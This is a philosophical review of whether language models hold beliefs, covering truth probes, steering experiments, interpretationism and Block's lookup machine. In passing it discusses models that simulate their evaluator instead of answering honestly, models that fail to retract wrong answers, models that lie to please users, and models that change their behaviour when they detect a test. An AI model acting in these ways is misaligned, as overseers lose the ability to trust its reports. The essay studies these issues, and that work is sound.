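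*Uniformity* requires that one method of reading the state work for all subjects. A direction in the activations fails if it separates true from false statements about cities but not about numbers. The condition matters in practice because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves, and they can do so only if a method developed on known facts also works on those questions. Uniformity is harder to defend as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal and still, in some sense, have beliefs. Fodor's schema doesn't require uniformity either, because one computational relation could take different physical forms for different subjects.

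*Use* requires that the model draw on the state as a believer draws on a belief. Suppose researchers ask a model what to take on a walk in the rain and offer it an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. They then push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on the state they changed. If it still recommends the umbrella, the researchers may be using a state that the model does not use.

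### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, a small neural network, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of OPT-6.7B, a language model from Facebook. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true. Examples include "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". The probe did fairly well when they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, which meant it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about, say, animals.

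Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Using activations taken four layers before the end, their best probes correctly classified 73% of statements about animals, 82% of scientific facts and 88% of statements about cities. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated scientific facts was 37%, which is worse than guessing. When they trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated scientific facts was still only 57%.

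A probe that detected a general representation of truth should have worked on negated sentences too. These probes apparently detected something that coincides with truth in simple positive sentences. But a probe can fail even if the model represents truth. A reader of *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, objected that middle layers would have been a better place to look because late layers deal more with word choice.

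Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They relied on coherence instead. For each statement x⁺ they took its negation x⁻, and trained a probe p, whose output is a number between 0 and 1, to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

> [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency condition, is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could satisfy this condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes that. The two terms add up to 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.0001 for outputs of 0.99 and 0.01. Because the second term favors extreme outputs, the outputs can at best show what a model believes, not how confident it is.

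Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, slightly better than asking the models directly. For GPT-J, the only model they tested of the type now used in chatbots, accuracy was 62.1%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, the probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Most of the probes had learned to detect the word "not". At one layer, the average output was 0.990 for positive sentences and 0.012 for negated ones. Such a probe keeps both terms of the loss close to zero whether or not the sentences are true. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide which sentences contained a negation, but the adjustment didn't work here.

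A better adjustment might remove this particular problem, but a more general one would remain. Coherence can rule out some properties that a probe might be detecting, but it can't single out truth, because many other properties are just as coherent. For example, a probe that detected what most people believe would give the false statement "Napoleon was unusually short" a high number and "Napoleon was not unusually short" a low one, and the two would add up to 1.

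### Two directions instead of one

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler probe in 2023. They averaged a model's activations over true statements and over false ones, then took the direction from one average to the other. In sufficiently large models, these directions clearly separated true statements from false ones, and a direction found on one dataset often worked on others. But the direction for positive statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones.

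Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the difference by proposing that truth occupies a two-dimensional region of the activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the two directions as a general truth direction and one that is sensitive to polarity, meaning whether a sentence contains a negation. With symbols from *Social Priors* (2026), which uses the method, the model of a statement's activations is:

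> a = μ + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P

Here μ is the average for statements of that kind, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction is t_G, and the polarity-sensitive direction is t_P.

As a toy example, let μ be zero, t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2). The table gives each statement's activations and its score along two directions that a probe might use.

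| Statement | Activations | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Beijing is in Peru | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in Peru | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Beijing is not in China | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the positive statements would learn something like (1, 2), which separates them most widely. It would then misclassify every negated statement. This may partly explain why accuracy on negated facts fell below 50% in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment, although their probes were more complex. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn (1, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

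The product τ × p is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. So the polarity-sensitive direction carries information about whether Beijing and China belong together, while the general direction carries information about whether the whole sentence is true. This resembles Othello-GPT, where a probe for black and white failed because colour was the product of two things the network encoded.

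Negated sentences also help test the suspicion that truth probes only detect likely sentences. A model gives a high probability to text in which "Beijing" and "China" occur together, even if the sentence says that Beijing is not in China. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports that the correlation between the truth of negated sentences and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish translations. The false sentences were thus generally more probable. A probe for likelihood would therefore do worse than chance on these datasets, but truth probes often did well.

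*Social Priors* provides more recent evidence. The researchers fitted a general truth direction once, on Qwen3-32B, using four sets of 354 statements about cities and Spanish translations, with and without negation. They then applied it unchanged to 200 new statements in 15 versions of the model. When a true and a false statement were picked at random, the true one scored higher between 94% and 100% of the time, depending on the version. Some versions had been trained on documents describing one of four different worlds. In all 12 cases that the researchers could test, negating claims about a version's own world lowered their truth scores, while negating claims about the other three worlds raised them.

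The direction is less reliable for judging single statements. At a threshold that misclassified only 1% of false statements as true, it correctly classified about half of the true ones in the typical version. This is good evidence that the models distinguish truth from falsehood in general, but weak evidence that a model believes a particular statement.

### A test of all four conditions

Most of these experiments bear on one or two of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four in a range of language models. The title is a pun on "attention heads", the many components that work in parallel in each layer's attention mechanism. Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on the output of single heads as well as on the main list of activations that passes from layer to layer.

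Researchers have used linear probes and controls to test whether a probe's success reflects what the model represents. A common control is to train an identical probe on randomly assigned labels. If it learns those labels almost as well as the real ones, the probe can fit arbitrary labels, and its success is little evidence about the model. Linear probes are less likely to do this than Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which had three hidden layers.

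Large models did well on accuracy, as their activations separated true statements from false ones. To test use, Mendozza and Søgaard steered the models along the directions the probes had found, which reliably changed the models' later behavior. The two results matter together because steering alone could work with a direction unrelated to truth.

Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence, which they measured partly with calibrated probes. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements to which it gives a 70% probability are true. Calibration lets researchers treat a probe's outputs as probabilities and check whether they obey the rules of probability. Mendozza and Søgaard also tested probes on datasets not used in training.

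As for uniformity, training a probe on varied data produced a truth direction that held across subjects. Someone monitoring a model needs such a direction, but the result depends on how the researchers trained the probe. If several directions each track truth on different subjects, a probe trained on all the subjects may find a compromise that works tolerably on each. The result shows that a single direction can be read from the model, but not whether the model itself relies on one.

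Single attention heads gave the most encouraging results. This matters for the vehicle account, which requires something inside the system that could carry a content. One head among hundreds is a more definite candidate than all of a model's activations together, and researchers can disable or alter it separately. But a head is not necessarily a belief, since the same head presumably processes statements about many unrelated subjects. At most, the vehicle would be what the head computes for a particular statement.

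Mendozza and Søgaard connect their results to *functionalism*, the view that a state is a belief because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of. They mention "minimal functionalism", which requires a state to fill only a basic version of the belief role, and conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes if a theory of this kind is right. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similar position. It calls a belief defined purely by its function an "F-belief", and argues that a model's F-beliefs would be real mental states, though they might lack the experience or the integration with other states that human beliefs have.

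Coherence is the weakest part of this case. A system that did little more than look up facts and repeat them could still score high on accuracy and use. A believer differs from such a system largely because its beliefs fit together and it draws conclusions from them. A minimal functionalist can correctly reply that people are only moderately coherent too, but she then has to say how much coherence is enough, and she can't determine that from the experiments.

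### True, or only widely accepted?

A probe learns to predict labels written by people, who have to choose statements they can label without controversy. These tend to be statements that most people accept and that anyone can check online. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true and verifiable" and "accepted by the scientific community". They compare such a probe to an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal and label a cow on a beach as a camel.

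*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives a clear example of when better probing can't help. It studies "belief states" in a technical sense. A simple random process moves between hidden states and emits symbols, and an observer's belief state is the list of probabilities she should assign to the hidden states after seeing the symbols. The researchers asked whether a model's activations carry these probabilities or only the model's prediction of the next symbol. For one process, the hidden-state probabilities and the next-symbol prediction can each be calculated from the other with weighted sums, so no linear probe could tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires a different process. Likewise, someone who wants to know whether a probe detects truth or acceptance needs statements on which the two differ.

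*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. The researchers trained one probe to separate true from false statements, and another to separate the old beliefs from statements that were false even by the standards of the time. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. They should have been similar if the truth probe had been detecting whether people have ever found a claim convincing. The researchers still warn that their truth probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than what the model believes.

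This result separates truth from past acceptance but not from present acceptance, since people now also accept the true statements used to train the probe. Popular myths would be a better test. Suppose a model's training data includes both jokes about Napoleon's height and historians' corrections of them. If the model marks "Napoleon was unusually short" as false, the mark isn't tracking popular opinion, though it might still be tracking expert opinion. Testing for that would require cases where the experts are wrong, which the people writing the labels usually can't identify.

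This difficulty extends beyond probes to human beliefs. A woman who accepts whatever historians say about Napoleon has beliefs about him, even though her beliefs match expert opinion better than they match the facts. Explaining why they are about him requires a theory of content, and the choice between "true" and "accepted by experts" is a version of the disjunction problem. Better experiments can rule out crude alternatives, such as the presence of "not", the likelihood of the words, or popularity, but they can't rule out every alternative.

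### Why perfect feedback does not guarantee honesty

A more direct approach would be to train a model to say what it believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that one broad class of training methods can't guarantee that it will. Latent knowledge here means knowledge about things the people asking can't observe.

One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer grades its answers and is always right during training. The system could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies would score perfectly in training, but they would give different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

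Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a probability model of its environment. An answer y to a question about some variable Y is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more probable:

> Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes), for every other value y′

Honesty therefore differs from truthfulness. A referee who calls a player offside because he trusts a linesman's mistaken signal is honest but wrong.

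The theorem assumes that the reward depends on the evaluator's best guess about whether each answer is correct. It also assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some in a situation outside them, and that the training method might produce any agent that performs optimally throughout training. Finally, it assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator.

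The main theorem shows what is possible, not how likely it is. Its strongest assumption is that training favours no solution over another, whereas real training methods do favour some, perhaps simpler ones. However, nobody has shown that these methods favour honest solutions.

The theorem is about training that depends on an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out reading beliefs from activations. If anything, it gives a reason to try, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. But the same ambiguity can arise with a probe. Suppose a model represents both whether code is correct and what the engineer would say about it. If the two agree on every labelled example, a probe with perfect accuracy could be detecting either. Researchers who study the inside of a model have more options than a trainer who sees only answers, because they can look for both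 representations and find out what the model uses each one for.

### Steering and the other ways it could work

Levinstein and Herrmann use a story to explain why a perfectly accurate probe might still not reveal a model's beliefs. A man forecasts stock prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what his uncle tells him. But they aren't his uncle's beliefs, since the uncle buys shares based on his own wrong predictions. Similarly, a probe could combine information from a model's activations to judge whether a statement is true, even if that judgment plays no part in what the model does.

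Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses the activations that seemed to encode truth. They gave it a prompt such as "Determine whether the following statement is true or false: Paris is in France", altered those activations, and checked whether the model became more likely to answer "False". Systematic changes of this kind show that the activations affect the output, but not that the model now treats the statement as false, because the intervention might only have made it more likely to write the word "False". Shifting the activations by the same amount in a random direction is a useful control, but wouldn't rule out this possibility.

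Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accurate beliefs help liars as well as honest people, which suggests a better test. Researchers could ask the model to lie about where Paris is while pushing its activations for "Paris is in France" towards falsehood. A liar who believed that Paris was not in France would say that it was. If steering makes the model deny that Paris is in France whether it is answering honestly or lying, the direction probably affects the choice of words. If steering has opposite effects in the two cases, the direction behaves much more like a belief that combines with a goal. The umbrella example works on the same principle, because the answer never mentions whether anything is true.

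*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It examines whether models retract wrong answers they have just given, which they usually don't, even when they have the knowledge to recognize the mistake. The researchers used truth directions to read whether a model represented its own answer as correct. Models tended to represent answers they stood by as correct and answers they retracted as incorrect, even where these representations didn't match the facts. Steering the representations changed whether the models retracted their answers.

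These findings are good evidence that the models use the state, because taking back an answer involves more than producing the word "false". The state also guided behaviour when it was wrong, as one would expect of a mistaken belief. This is compatible with making accuracy a condition, since the condition applies only to subjects on which the model should be right. But the marks often diverged from what the models otherwise seemed to know, so a model may have stored the right answer and still mark its own wrong answer as correct. It is not obvious which of these states should count as its belief.

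Some researchers doubt the usual interpretation of probing and steering. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), subtitled "We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts", describes what these methods target in terms of a model's possible answers. On this kind of view, a truth direction might reflect which answer the model is about to give. That would still be a real state with effects, but closer to being about to say something than to believing it. This would explain steering that changes "True" to "False" more easily than steering that changes a choice between umbrellas and newspapers.

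### From representations of truth to attitudes

Even a perfect truth direction would reveal only one aspect of a model's mind, if the model has one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes generally, including goals, probabilities and suppositions as well as beliefs. Much interpretability research looks for concepts, such as a pattern of activations that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers points out that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system doesn't reveal whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or just be supposing that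 one has.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows how a network can represent a content separately from the attitude towards it. Steele and colleagues told models things like "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". Capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna and "red" when asked about the world. The researchers took the part of the activations that carried the colour when the question was about Anna's belief, and swapped it into the computation for a question about reality. This moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way to the swapped colour in three models, compared with 3% for a baseline. The models thus seem to use one slot for the colour in both cases, and nothing in the slot seems to indicate whether the colour is real or only what Anna believes. A separate mechanism selects the colour that answers the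 question.

This resembles the belief box, in which one inner sentence can serve as the content of a belief, a hope or a fear. It also shows how a probe could mislead, since someone who read only the slot would find "blue" and might conclude that the model believed the cup was blue. But the experiment examines how models track other people's beliefs, and doesn't show that a model's own beliefs and suppositions work the same way.

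Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a system that would record all of an AI's most relevant propositional attitudes as they change. Each entry might give a proposition, an attitude and, where appropriate, a probability. A truth direction could contribute to the entries for belief, but it couldn't supply the propositions, because researchers who use one normally choose the statement and test only whether the model represents it as true. A thought-logging system would have to identify which propositions the AI was considering without anyone suggesting them.

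Chalmers also allows for attitudes that don't fit ordinary words. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, and he counts these as *generalised* propositional attitudes even if a thermostat has no mind. The project can therefore proceed without first settling whether AI systems have minds. But a complete log would leave the original question partly open. It could show that a model represents New Orleans as being in Louisiana, and treats this as settled when it answers questions, without showing that the model believes it in the sense that a person does.

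Chalmers compares the project with *radical interpretation*, which David Lewis described as working out what a man, Karl, believes, wants and means from only the physical facts about him. Lewis let the interpreter use all of those facts, including what goes on in Karl's head, while Davidson allowed only Karl's behaviour. Truth probes belong to Lewis's version. Friedman and Duede doubt that such probes can distinguish a model that believes something from one that merely accepts it for practical purposes, unless researchers also observe how the model behaves in many situations.

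## Can behaviour justify belief attributions without inner structure?

Davidson let his interpreter use only Karl's behaviour as evidence because he thought Karl's behaviour, in its surroundings, determines what Karl believes. If the same is true of language models, researchers don't need probes to find out whether a model believes that New Orleans is in Louisiana.

Dennett's version of interpretationism relies on what he called the *intentional stance*. An interpreter who takes this stance towards a machine treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it wants and what it ought to believe given the information it has received, then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. She can therefore predict the machine without calculating what every current in it will do, which is possible in principle, or relying on knowledge of what each part is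 for.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and one test fails with a message that names a file. An engineer who knows nothing about the model's weights can predict that the agent will open the file, change something and run the test again. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that such agents have beliefs about the code, want to do what the user asked and intend to carry out the current plan, which the agents often write down and then follow.

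An interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together. An agent that deletes a file may believe the file is unused and want a tidy program, or believe the file is essential and want to break the program. The deletion fits both descriptions, and the interpreter would need a longer record of the agent's behaviour to favour one of them.

Goldstein and Levinstein also raise the doubt that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt. This objection seems weak, since an employee who fixes whatever her manager tells her to fix still has beliefs about the code. They take instability more seriously. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, no single set of beliefs and desires predicts what it does. The model might still have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often say things it doesn't believe. But an interpreter who can explain any inconsistency as a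 lie can attribute almost any belief, so this reply needs a way to predict when the model will lie.

### Does a believer have to feel anything?

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel classes interpretationism and dispositionalism as "superficial" theories, on which a system's deep structure doesn't matter. Superficialists can still disagree about chatbots, because they differ over what counts as the surface. For a behaviourist, only outward behaviour counts. Schwitzgebel imagines a creature of solid balsa wood that would always act just like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous. Such a creature is presumably impossible, but a behaviourist has to say that it would believe the dungarees are hideous.

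Behaviourists can also disagree about which dispositions belief requires. If it requires dispositions to act with a body in a shared world, a nursing robot might have beliefs but a model that only produces text could not. If dispositions to use language are enough, the text-only model might have beliefs too.

Schwitzgebel's own account, set out in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have opinions about the weather but can't act on them. Schwitzgebel can count them as believers because they have the right experiences and their inability to act explains the missing behaviour. A chatbot may have the right behaviour but no experiences. On his account such a system would be at best a borderline believer, so whether ChatGPT believes anything depends partly on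 whether it is conscious. He expects people to disagree about AI consciousness for a long time.

In the meantime, people will want to say that a nursing robot "knows" where the pills are. Schwitzgebel therefore defines a substitute for belief that leaves experience out. He marks it with an asterisk, but it has nothing to do with Field's "believes\*", so "behavioural belief" is a clearer name here. A language model has a behavioural belief that P if, roughly:

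- it consistently affirms P when asked;
- it often relies on P when P bears on another question;
- it rarely denies P or claims not to know;
- it draws the obvious conclusions from P and its other behavioural beliefs;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then counted along the row and changed its answer to cobalt. He judged that the models of the time didn't generally meet his conditions, although they did well on common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. His conditions are more useful than that judgment, which is now old.

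Schwitzgebel includes experience because people care about it when they attribute beliefs. Someone who asks whether a friend finds plaid dungarees hideous wants to know how she will feel about them as well as what she will say. This is persuasive for opinions about clothes but less so for the belief that the pills are in the second drawer, where a patient mainly needs to know which drawer the robot will open. Schwitzgebel himself expects people to find the asterisk too much trouble and end up using the ordinary word "believes" for robots.

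### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationism makes the testable claim that attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this claim on nine models, using 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the models read profiles of patients from an American health survey and judged whether each had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they judged which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

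Smolin and Wilder asked each model sixteen separate questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, one answered with a number and two by multiple choice. The other thirteen required a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to recommend screening the patient. Four gave a probability above which the model should act, four offered a bet, and four specified how much worse it would be to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm.

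They matched these decisions so that a single degree of belief would imply the same answer in each format. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If p is the probability that the patient has it, the expected gain is:

> p × r − (1 − p) × 1

This is positive exactly when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). For r = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A model trying to win points should therefore accept this bet for the same patients it would screen if told to screen anyone with at least a 20% probability of disease. It should also screen those patients if told that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test.

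Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's answers about a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they supposed that:

> log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case. β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without some restriction like this, the test would be trivial, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any pattern of answers.

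They then took new cases, inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. When they predicted the decisions from the probability judgments, or the reverse, the predictions for the most capable models ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

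The weaker models were also inconsistent, often needing to be more confident to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Their decisions still varied systematically with z, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief that they don't hold directly as probabilities. The strongest models showed little of this inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder could also predict these models' decisions quite accurately in an area or format they had left out when fitting the equation.

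However, the inferred beliefs weren't fixed in advance. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave depended on the line of reasoning they had followed. Answers a model gave after the same reasoning therefore usually predicted its decision better than answers it gave after different reasoning.

Smolin and Wilder decline to conclude that language models really have beliefs. They say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs, and they leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of inner state. They also warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence in the way people do. Their tests covered only one-off decisions about questions with two possible answers.

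For an interpretationist, this is good evidence against the objection that models are too unstable to have beliefs, at least for the strongest models on questions like these. It won't persuade anyone who thinks belief takes more than predictable behaviour. A short program that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with the right threshold would do perfectly on the medical questions. Dennett, who attributed beliefs to a chess machine, might accept that the program has a few beliefs about kidney disease. Others will say that a believer needs a much wider range of behaviour, which language models have and the program lacks.

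The prompts may also have made coherence easier, since they asked the models to reason before answering. A model could have written down a probability each time and then applied the rule in the question. An interpretationist needn't object, because people also make decisions by working things out on paper. But the result doesn't show that a model would be as coherent if it had to act without estimating anything first.

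### Believing something and going along with it

A woman who is having her roof repaired may budget £12,000, the top of the builder's estimate, although she thinks the bill will be about £9,000. Philosophers say she *accepts* the higher figure for budgeting but doesn't believe it. Michael Bratman, who developed this distinction, held that acceptance can reasonably vary with what is at stake, whereas belief should depend on the evidence and stay the same across practical situations.

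Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, because a state of acceptance can also guide what a model does, apply to many subjects and fit reasonably well with the model's other states. It could therefore meet most of the conditions that researchers use to identify a belief. Probes also face a problem if a model's beliefs are fragmented, because a probe that measures the model's state in one kind of situation could miss what it believes in another.

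Friedman and Duede propose to study models as biologists study animals, by observing behaviour in many environments before deciding what to look for inside. Examining a single ostrich feather, for example, would not reveal that birds can fly. For a language model, the environment is a conversation, and researchers can vary it by changing the model's training, its standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, or how much of the earlier conversation the model can still read. They also want tests to be *severe*, meaning that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

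One of Friedman and Duede's examples is a 2025 experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as whether to pick disposable or reusable cutlery. The models then debated the issue, faced attempts at persuasion, or did research and reading. Afterwards, both their stated views and their choices had often shifted. Friedman and Duede admit that one can report this result without saying that the models believe anything. They claim only that researchers can answer many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, without first settling whether it has beliefs. They don't claim that belief consists in behaviour.

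The roof provides an example of a test that could separate belief from acceptance. Suppose a language agent manages the woman's household accounts and budgets £12,000 for the repair. The budget alone doesn't show what the agent expects. If running short would be nine times as bad as leaving money idle, the formula for bets implies that the agent should set aside the extra money as long as there is more than a 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, chance of needing it. Researchers would have to change the situation and see what happens to the figure:

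| What the agent has to do | If it believes the roof will cost £12,000 | If it expects £9,000 but accepts £12,000 for budgeting |
|---|---|---|
| Set a budget when running short would be disastrous | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Set a budget when running short wouldn't matter | £12,000 | £9,000 |
| Forecast the bill, with marks only for accuracy | £12,000 | £9,000 |
| Forecast it again after learning that similar roofs nearby cost £9,000 | Closer to £9,000 | £9,000 |

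The middle two rows are the most useful for telling belief from acceptance, because they change the agent's purpose or the stakes but not its evidence about roofs. The last row tests whether the figure responds to evidence, as a belief should. If the forecast instead changed with the subject of the conversation, from £12,000 when discussing builders to £9,000 when discussing neighbours, fragmented belief would explain this better than acceptance.

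Smolin and Wilder's bets already vary the stakes modestly. If a model had treated the disease as more likely whenever missing it carried a larger penalty, it would have acted at lower probabilities than its instructions implied. The strongest models stayed fairly close to the instructed thresholds, as one would expect of belief. But imaginary points put only mild pressure on a model, and it might behave differently when a user's money depends on the answer.

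The roof example also shows a limit to Friedman and Duede's criticism of probes. While the agent sets the first budget, a probe might well give "the roof will cost £12,000" the same score whether the agent believes it or merely accepts it. But researchers could also apply the probe while the agent makes its forecast, and might then find a difference. Friedman and Duede allow that someone might design data for such a probe, though they think this would be a research project in itself. Their argument is a good reason to observe a model in many situations, but a much weaker reason to treat the model's outputs as better evidence than its activations once the situations vary.

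### Imitating a believer

When a person says she is sure that New Orleans is in Louisiana, she usually says so because she is sure. Language models learned to produce such sentences from people who believed them, and could presumably produce them without believing anything. Their behaviour may therefore be weaker evidence of belief than the same behaviour in a person.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his moves reflect only the grandmasters' intelligence, and anyone who learned how he chose them would stop taking them as evidence of his own.

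A model that repeats a familiar fact may be doing something similar to Jones, who always has a grandmaster's reply to the position in front of him. The comparison is less convincing when a model finds the mistake in a program that its user wrote that morning. Nobody has yet said what is wrong with that program, so the model can only succeed by using what it has learned in a new way. To imitate an expert on problems the expert has never seen, a model may need much of what makes the expert good at solving them.

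Imitation can also hide which beliefs a model has. A model playing a flat-earther will consistently deny that the earth is round, and tests that leave it in the role will measure the character's opinions. Changing the prompt and the model's task should help separate these from the model's own beliefs. This is harder if the model can detect that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour, a possibility that Friedman and Duede acknowledge.

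Looking inside could help in such a case, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models. They conclude that finding out whether models have beliefs will be easier if belief requires inner representations than if interpretationism is true, because behavioural evidence is much more limited about models than about people. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Researchers can read every number in a model and still not know what role a given pattern plays until they see what the model does in different circumstances.

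Goldstein and Levinstein are right about access but probably underestimate the behavioural evidence. Researchers can rerun a model from the same starting point as often as they like, changing one word each time. Smolin and Wilder relied on this when they asked sixteen separate questions about each patient. A human doctor would have remembered her earlier answers and might have tried to be consistent with them. The behavioural evidence about models covers fewer kinds of activity than the evidence about people, but it is better controlled.

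### A machine that looks up every answer

Block used another example to argue that no amount of behavioural evidence could be enough. Imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. There are a vast number of these, but not infinitely many, since there are only so many strings of letters that anyone could type in that time. A large team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one party responds sensibly throughout, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record the whole list in a machine, which then works as follows:

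1. The user types a sentence.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence.
3. It picks one of them at random and prints the next line.
4. The user replies, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything the user typed, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, so if he is right, the machine has no beliefs either. Two systems could then behave alike in every possible conversation even though only one had beliefs.

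Neither the time limit nor the restriction to text is essential. The programmers could prepare for a conversation of any fixed length. Block also argues that a robot's cameras and other senses could register only finitely many inputs in a given time, so the programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for every sequence of inputs.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. For this reply to work, the machine must behave differently from an intelligent person. It couldn't discuss this morning's news, for example, because the programmers finished their list before it happened. But Block anticipates this example. An intelligent person who had spent twenty-five years on a desert island couldn't discuss the news either, and the programmers could choose to imitate him.

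Dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel, who count dispositions to have experiences as part of belief, have an easier answer. If the machine feels nothing, it lacks many of a believer's dispositions, so they can deny that it fully believes anything without mentioning its list. Anyone who thinks that behaviour alone is enough can't give that answer. They can either insist that the machine has beliefs, which few people will accept, or admit that it matters how a system produces its behaviour.

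No language model could be a machine of this kind. Suppose a user could choose among only 1,000 sentences at each of twenty turns. The number of possible sequences would be:

> 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

The earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, far fewer than the number of possible input sequences, so a model that responds sensibly to most of these sequences must use the same weights to produce many different answers. It may still have memorised some answers, as the network that learned clock arithmetic did at first.

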